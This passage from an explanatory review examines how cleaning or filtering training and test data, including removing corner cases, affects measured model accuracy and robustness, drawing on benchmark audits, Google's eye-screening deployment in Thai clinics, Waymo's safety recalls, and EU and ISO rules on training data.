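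where the pᵢ add up to 1 and b depends on how widely the accuracies are spread. Harmony is close to 1 when the parts are similar in size and accuracy, and close to 0 when one part dominates.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured harmony for 36 language models on 19 multiple-choice tests. They then deleted questions that were very similar to others, removing more where harmony was low. Average accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. The choice of test questions can therefore considerably change the same model's score.

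Harmony would not have revealed the damage in the invented example, though. With common and rare inputs as the two parts, it is about 0.08 both before and after removal. That low value correctly indicates that the average mostly reflects common inputs. But b grows in proportion to the gap between the two groups, so harmony does not reflect the drop in accuracy on rare inputs from 60% to 20%. Accuracy on each group is simpler and more informative here.

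### Cleaning training and test data differently

Database researchers have compared cleaning the training set with cleaning the test set more systematically. *CleanML* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2019) tested cleaning on 14 real datasets, mostly with naturally occurring errors. It covered missing values, outliers, duplicates, inconsistent entries and wrong labels, and used seven kinds of classifier, none of them a deep network. For each combination, it recorded whether cleaning had a positive, negative or insignificant effect, with separate results for cleaning the training and test sets. It also corrected for the number of comparisons, because with so many, some results would look significant by chance.

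*The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines* (Nevin, Lees and Groth, 2025) summarises findings from CleanML and later work. In CleanML, cleaning consistently affected performance. Guha and colleagues later found that automatic cleaning can make a model less fair, partly because missing values are more common in the records of disadvantaged groups.

Nevin and colleagues then examined what happens when developers clean the two sets differently. This is common because a company may improve its data cleaning without retraining its model. Nevin and colleagues cite an estimate that a machine-learning project costs between $26,000 and $300,000.

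They used two of the CleanML datasets. One task was to predict a person's age from US census records, and the other was to predict the price of an Airbnb rental. For the rentals, they combined different ways of treating missing values, outliers and duplicates into 98 cleaning procedures. They tried every pairing of a training-set procedure with a test-set procedure on 20 random splits of the data. The models were random forests and two kinds of boosted decision trees.

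Cleaning the test data often affected the score more than cleaning the training data did. Deleting test records with missing values could lower or raise the score. On the census data, random forests did worst when the researchers deleted these records. On the Airbnb data, one kind of boosted trees scored higher with the records deleted than on any of the other test sets. A developer could therefore make a model look better or worse by choosing how to clean the test data.

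Some of the procedures also changed the answers by treating very high prices as outliers and replacing them with an average. If a villa costs $2,000 a night and the average rental costs $150, a cleaned test set may record $150 as the villa's correct price. A model that correctly predicts $2,000 for this rare input is then scored as having a large error.

Deleting incomplete records also affects some groups more than others. Based on the counts Nevin and colleagues give for the census data, deletion would remove the records of 6.8% of white people, 9.8% of Black people and 13.9% of Asian and Pacific Islander people. Deleting incomplete records from a test set would further reduce the evidence about the groups that already had the least.

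Cleaning the training data differently from the test data sometimes helped. For 93 of the 98 ways of cleaning the Airbnb test data, random forests did best when the training data had been cleaned in some other way. That count alone is weak evidence that mismatched cleaning helps, because if all 98 training procedures were equally good, the matching one would come first only about once in 98 times. The difference between the best procedure and the matching one was statistically significant in 87 cases, but the researchers had picked the best procedure from the same results. For one kind of boosted trees, the differences were not significant.

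Only six training procedures ever ranked first, which is a better reason to think that a mismatch between training and test data can help. Some ways of cleaning training data seem to suit many kinds of test data. These models are much simpler than deep networks, so the result may not carry over, but it gives developers who filter their training data no reason to filter the test data to match.

### When cleaning the test exposes failures

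The drawback of an uncleaned test set is that it contains label errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag probable errors in ten common test sets, had people check them, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. At that rate, a model that is always right scores about 97%. If another model scores 95%, developers may blame its errors on bad labels and stop looking for real ones.

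Correcting the label errors did not change how the models ranked on these tests. However, Nevin and colleagues cite the same study as finding that smaller models can do better than larger ones once the labels are corrected. Both could be true if the rankings reverse only when a larger share of the test is mislabelled.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tried to find the real model failures hidden among the bad labels. They gave several language models the questions from 15 tests that developers considered largely solved. Whenever at least one model's answer differed from the recorded one, a person inspected the question. The researchers corrected recorded answers that were wrong and deleted questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a reliable model should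 score 100%.

The table shows four of the tests. SVAMP and GSM8K contain school maths problems, SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension, and Winograd tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The errors are averages over 24 models.

| Test | Questions, before → after | Errors per model, before → after | Errors due to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 300 → 273 | 18.8 → 4.3 | 77% |
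| GSM8K | 300 → 274 | 10.1 → 5.2 | 48% |
| SQuAD2.0 | 250 → 164 | 56.2 → 9.9 | 82% |
| Winograd | 200 → 195 | 16.6 → 15.0 | 10% |

Cleaning lowered the number of errors, so the models looked better. But each remaining error was a genuine failure, and Vendrow and colleagues could search these failures for patterns. One model sometimes rounded up an answer that was already a whole number. When asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 pupils need, it correctly calculated 737 but answered 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Three other models named the first event more than 85% of the time when asked which of two events happened second.

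A corner-case filter deletes examples because they are hard for a model. These researchers also deleted examples, but they used a model's errors only to choose which questions a person would read, and they kept hard questions in the test if the answers were clear.

### Inspecting only the questions a model gets wrong

Even this approach can favour the models. Reviewers delete flawed questions that models get wrong, but they don't inspect a question if every model happens to give the recorded answer. A flawed question of this kind stays in the test and raises every model's score.

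An audit of six physics tests shows how much this choice can matter. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 308 cases in which a model's answer seemed wrong. They attributed 194 of these errors to the question or its reference answer, 95 to the automatic grader and only 19 to the model. After the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

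That rise came almost entirely from deleting questions. Before the audit, the model answered an average of 95.5 of the 202 questions correctly over four attempts. Afterwards, it answered about 91 of the remaining 116 correctly. The physicists had reviewed only questions that the model failed on every attempt in an earlier run, so any flawed questions that it had answered correctly at least once stayed in the test. If the physicists judged the 86 deleted questions correctly, the old score was much too low, but the new one may be somewhat too high.

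Ansari and colleagues mostly avoided this problem when they cleaned CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory. Physicists reviewed all 50 questions, including those the model had answered correctly, then repaired 29 and deleted only one. Accuracy still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, which is better evidence that the original test understated the model's ability than a gain from deleting failed questions would be.

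Some of the questions that the model kept failing involved corner cases. One asked whether a certain system is superconducting. The question allowed the case where electrons cannot move between sites, which makes superconductivity impossible, and the model overlooked this case on all four attempts.

The share of apparent errors that are the model's fault varies greatly between tests. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) describes an audit of a medical calculation test. Of the 58 errors that remained after a strong model retried the difficult cases, 29 were probably the model's fault, 19 came from the recorded answers or the grading, and 10 were unclear. Developers therefore cannot assume that the last few errors on a test are caused by faults in the test.

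### Current models on simple tasks

Vendrow and colleagues tested models available in January 2025, and even the best made mistakes on primary-school maths. Newer models have since overtaken them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on current models with different simple tasks, many of them about images. The test has 136 families of four closely related prompts, and a model passes a family only if it answers each prompt correctly four times in a row.

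GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts and passed 92.4% of the families, while Claude Fable 5.2 was right on 93.4% of single attempts but passed only 73.7%. The five best models passed 85.8% of the families on average.

These failures are mostly tied to particular prompts. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have gotten all 16 answers right in about 70% of the families. It did so in many more because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts that it failed repeatedly. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of 18 models failed the same prompt. That prompt accounted for 78 wrong answers, and the other three together for 11. The prompts differed only in details that should not have affected their difficulty, so the one most models failed resembles a corner case in the formal sense.

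The scores are not comparable with those on the platinum benchmarks. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development, so the test is harder for models than an ordinary sample of simple questions. They also deleted a family unless at least three of four people solved its original prompt. To check whether this filter mattered, they repeated the analysis on the 86 families whose original prompt all four people had solved. The gap between what models can do at least once and what they do every time hardly changed. A study of corner-case removal could likewise report its results for several cut-offs.

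### A test that tells repair from concealment

A convincing test of removing corner cases needs six parts. The first is a test set that the developer sets aside before any filtering. People may correct its labels, but should delete an input only if they can point to a fault in it. They should also inspect a random sample of the inputs that the models get right, to avoid the bias in the physics audit.

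The second part is a random-removal control. The developer trains one set of networks on all the data, one on the filtered data, and one on data with the same number of examples per class removed at random. Each set needs several networks, because chance alone can shift robust accuracy by half a point or more. In the invented example, suppose random removal leaves accuracy at 96.9% on common inputs and 55% on rare ones. Removing corner cases rather than random examples then accounts for a gain of 1.1 points on common inputs and a loss of 35 points on rare ones.

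Third, the developer should score the removed examples separately. The filtered network has never trained on them, so they work as extra test inputs for it, but the original network may have memorised them. For a fair comparison, the developer would divide the removed examples into parts, for example ten, and test each part on a network trained on all the other data. This measures how well a network handles these examples when it has trained on others like them. People also need to check a sample of the labels, because a network should not be marked down for failing to reproduce a wrong label.

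The fourth part is worst-group accuracy, which requires enough test examples of each group. With 50 rare test inputs, 60% accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points, so a loss of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. With 500 inputs, the standard error is about 2 points. The developer may have to collect more rare inputs for the test and give them less weight in the overall average.

The fifth is a strong attack that adapts to each retrained network, rather than a fixed set of adversarial images made for the original network.

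Finally, the developer should search for corner cases again, since removal may have created new ones, just as removing images in the privacy experiments left others newly exposed. Surprise adequacy could guide the search. Its values depend on each network's own activations, so it would be safer to compare networks by their number of errors among, for example, the 1,000 most surprising inputs than by their scores. A search that finds nothing new is limited evidence that none exist, because, as Ouyang and colleagues point out, nobody can generate every corner case that occurs in the real world.

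If the gain disappears on the unfiltered test set or under the stronger attack, removal changed only the measured robustness. If the gain survives but accuracy falls on the removed examples or on a rare group, removal moved the weakness to those inputs. Removal counts as a repair only if it outperforms the random control without lowering accuracy on any group or creating new corner cases.

Published studies already contain most of these parts, though not together.

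| Part of the test | Studies that include it |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered test set | Lee and colleagues; Dong and colleagues; Feldman and Zhang |
| Random-removal control | Dong and colleagues; Feldman and Zhang |
| Removed examples scored separately | Lee and colleagues, under attack; Feldman and Zhang, without an attack |
| Worst-group accuracy | Vysogorets and colleagues; Hassan and colleagues; Mulchandani and Kim |
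| Strong attack on the retrained network | Lee and colleagues; Dong and colleagues |
| New search after retraining | Carlini and colleagues, for privacy only |

The three studies that report worst-group accuracy measured it on unattacked inputs, and two of them tested methods meant to save computing time. The experiment by Lee and colleagues comes close to the full design but lacks a random-removal control and robust accuracy for each class after removal. Adding both would require only more training runs and a breakdown of results by class.

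## Corner cases in deployed systems and in the rules for them

A deployed system has to deal with whatever inputs arrive, including those a filter would have deleted from a test set. Failures in Thai eye clinics and on American roads show how much harm can result when a system handles such inputs badly. These failures are weaker evidence about training data, because the companies involved have not published a comparison of the same system trained with and without the rare inputs.

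### Photographs that an eye-screening system refused

Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if doctors find it late. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose answer could take ten weeks. Google Health built a network that detects signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and can in principle give a result in under ten minutes. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used it in 11 Thai clinics.

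Google's medical AI rejected more than a fifth of the eye photographs that nurses took, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. The network was trained on high-quality scans, and its designers had set it to reject any image below a quality threshold. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that blurs and dark areas can hide the parts of the eye needed for a diagnosis.

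Patients whose photos the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Nurses sometimes believed that a rejected photo showed no disease, and they lost time retaking or editing photos. Slow internet connections caused further delays, which better training data would not have prevented. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports an upload time of 60 to 90 seconds per image.

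In response, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists looked at each refused photograph together with the patient's medical records and referred the patient only if necessary. Beede also wrote that AI systems need training to handle differences in lighting between clinics, but did not report that Google had retrained this one.

The quality threshold can distort accuracy figures in the same way as a filter on a test set. Suppose a system refuses a fifth of all photographs and has 95% accuracy on the rest. Only 76% of all photographs then get a correct answer. Refusing is still safer than guessing, as long as a specialist examines the patient soon afterwards.

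The network's medical accuracy was good in Thailand. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested it on 7,651 patients at nine sites. It caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the regional specialists who checked the same images caught 84.8%. About 31.5% of the patients received a referral, but that figure combines eye disease, poor vision and ungradable images, so it does not show how many people had to travel because of a bad photograph.

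### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

The best-documented driving failures of 2025 and 2026 involve Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. Waymo's reports are first-hand accounts, but the company decided how much to explain.

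Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped beside the bus. It then drove around the front of the bus and along its whole left side while students were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

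Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. This version sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus, so the car moved off. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to this behaviour and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November.

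The 12 citations cover only part of the problem. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, mentions 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented. The district had asked Waymo not to drive at times when students were boarding or leaving buses.

Cars also continued to pass stopped buses after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, describes one such case in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped correctly, then sent a remote assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

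In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in an online register of AI cases, the agency found that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished the update.

Stopped school buses are rare in two million miles of driving, but these cars had usually recognised the bus and stopped. They then moved off, in the first set of incidents because of a faulty prediction and in January because a person gave a wrong answer. Adding more pictures of school buses to the training data might not have prevented either kind of incident.

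### A flooded road and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim fix, which it applied the same day, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It was still working on a final fix when it filed the report in May.

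This fix keeps the cars away from the difficult inputs. The cars may handle floods as badly as before, but that matters less if they never encounter one. Deleting flooded roads from the training data would not do this, because the cars would still encounter them. The restriction works only if Waymo can predict where floods will occur.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions on which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs that closed a ramp. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that closed a lane. Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or may have failed to recognise the construction zone.

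Waymo restricted freeway driving and then updated the software on all the affected cars in June. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department cited three cars that had driven into construction zones near Burlingame. Another car had tried to pass a police car that was deliberately holding up traffic.

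*Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that two more recalls followed within days, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning places where people direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, Waymo's whole driverless fleet. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was still developing a remedy. The June update had evidently not solved the whole problem.

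### What the failures can show

These failures harmed both patients and Waymo. Engineers have linked accidents to corner cases for at least a decade. For example, Ouyang and colleagues cite the 2016 collision between a Tesla and a white trailer, in which the system failed to handle a white object against a bright sky and the trailer's height above the road.

To find out whether a lack of rare training data caused a failure, researchers would have to train the same system twice, with and without that data, and test both versions in the same situations. Nobody has published such a test for Google's screening system or for Waymo's cars. The screening system's refusals in the clinics come closest to a case of missing data, because the network was trained on better photographs than the nurses could take. But the refusals also depended on the threshold the designers had chosen, and a lower threshold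 would have reduced them without retraining.

The evidence from cars on public roads is less clear. Waymo did not mention training data in its reports on school buses, flooding and construction zones, and it left the form's field for the cause empty in all three. In the first two reports, the cars detected the hazard and then responded wrongly. The wrong response could still come from the training data. A network that learns from examples how to respond to deep water needs examples of cars stopping for it, and these are probably scarce. But if engineers wrote the response as a fixed rule, more data would not have changed it.

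The incident counts are also weak evidence of how often the cars fail. Thirteen entries into construction zones could be a high or a low rate, depending on how many such zones the cars passed safely. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses before it decided on that recall, but the recall report does not include the figures.

### How driving companies treat rare situations

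Driving companies usually try to collect more corner cases. The safety survey by Houben and colleagues, who include employees of BMW, Volkswagen, Audi, Bosch and Continental, describes corner-case selection as "of utmost importance" in building a dataset, because important recordings can otherwise get lost among the ordinary ones.

One way to find such recordings is active learning, in which a network chooses the examples for people to label next. The network processes the same unlabelled image several times, with a different random selection of its units switched off each time. If its answers vary widely, the network is uncertain, and a person labels the image. The network then trains on the new labels and the process repeats. Houben and colleagues caution that most studies of active learning have been academic, and that its usefulness for collecting real driving data still needs better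 evidence.

Tesla has described a more direct search for corner cases. At a 2019 investor event, Andrej Karpathy, who then led its AI work, said the network had detected a bicycle carried on the back of a car as a separate object. Tesla collected similar images from its customers' cars, labelled them correctly and retrained the network.

Companies also create rare situations artificially. They can alter existing images, for example by erasing random patches so that a network learns to recognise partly hidden objects, or they can generate entire scenes. In February 2026, Waymo presented a simulator that can produce events its cars would almost never record, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Houben and colleagues note that getting a model trained on synthetic images to work on real ones is a central difficulty. They also think no training set can realistically cover every situation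 a car might unexpectedly meet, such as a carnival or a cycling race, so they also want systems to detect unfamiliar inputs while driving.

Some evidence supports giving priority to difficult situations. In 2022, Bronstein and colleagues at Waymo reported that a planner, the part of the software that decides how the car should move, worked as well when trained on a tenth of the data as when trained on all of it. When they chose that tenth to favour difficult situations, in effect deleting mostly easy examples rather than corner cases, the planner had 15% fewer collisions in simulation than one trained on all the data.

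None of this refutes the experiments in which removal improved robustness, because those experiments measured something else. Waymo's researchers counted collisions in simulated traffic, while Lee and colleagues and Dong and colleagues counted correct answers on small photographs after an attacker had altered the pixels. A driving network could become better at recognising bicycles carried on cars and also slightly easier to fool with altered pixels. Xu and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-100: training on atypical images improved clean accuracy on other atypical images but lowered robust accuracy on typical ones.

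The examples Tesla added also differ from those a removal filter deletes, as did the test cases added in the retraining experiments. Tesla gave its network a group of similar pictures of bicycles on cars, all with checked labels, while a removal filter deletes single oddities whose labels nobody has checked.

### What the rules require of training data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers the data used to develop high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. The training, validation and test sets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". They must also take account of the setting where people will use the system, and developers must look for gaps in the data and decide how to address them. A company that sells an eye-screening system to clinics with poor lighting would therefore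 find it hard to justify a dataset of perfect photographs.

Article 10 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

Article 10 does not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves mostly to EU vehicle law. But the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI.

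Carmakers also follow technical standards such as ISO 21448, published in 2022, which covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken but the system cannot handle the situation. It divides driving situations into four groups, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer's task is to reduce the known hazards and search for the unknown ones. Waymo's flooded road was a known hazard by April 2026, and restricting where the system operates is one of the measures the standard allows.

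Under this standard, deleting rare scenes from the training data does not remove a hazard. Deleting them from the test data is worse, because the developer then stays unaware of a hazard they could have known about. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It calls for developers to set safety requirements for their datasets, check that the data meets them and keep the datasets up to date after the system goes into use.

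Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), where Ouyang and colleagues work, publishes a guideline on managing the quality of machine learning that separates two properties of a dataset, coverage and uniformity. Coverage means having enough data for every kind of situation the developer has identified, and uniformity means that situations appear in the data about as often as in real use. If snow makes up one scene in 10,000, a uniform set of 100,000 scenes contains about ten snowy ones, which may be far too few for coverage. The guideline gives coverage more weight when the main aim is to avoid serious risks.

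The Fraunhofer audit catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues divides reliability into performance in standard cases, robustness, and how well the system intercepts errors. Each has its own assessment and its own measures for data. Fairness is a separate dimension. If removing corner cases improves resistance to attacks but makes the model worse for a minority group, an auditor would record the gain and the loss separately, so the loss would not be hidden in a single average.

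### When "free of errors" and "representative" conflict

The two requirements in Article 10 conflict when rare examples are also the ones most often mislabeled. For example, a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 eye photographs might contain 8,000 sharp ones, 80 of them mislabeled, and 2,000 blurred ones, 200 of them mislabeled. Overall, 2.8% of the labels are wrong. Deleting all the blurred photographs would reduce this to 1%, but it would leave no examples of a kind of photograph that makes up a fifth of what the clinics produce.

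If specialists instead recheck the blurred photographs and correct 150 of the 200 errors, 1.3% of the labels remain wrong and the dataset keeps its full range. Photographs too blurred for a diagnosis can also stay, because "ungradable" is a correct label for them. The network needs such examples to learn when not to give a diagnosis. Rechecking costs more than deleting, but the words "to the best extent possible" suggest that a developer should at least consider it.

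A developer using a cheaper automatic filter would find it hard to meet both requirements. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues with 5% corrupted images, the cleaner removed about two uncorrupted images for every corrupted one. The developer could show a much lower error rate, but would also have to show that the uncorrupted images removed did not come mainly from one kind of patient or clinic. Article 10 also covers test data, so running the same filter over the test set would not show that the requirements were met. The developer would need something closer to the six-part test described earlier.

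Even a dataset that is representative and free of errors can lack the examples that matter most. If cars encounter a dangerously flooded fast road once in ten million miles, a representative recording of one million miles will probably contain no such road. Developers who need the network to handle flooded roads have to collect or simulate more examples than a representative sample would contain.
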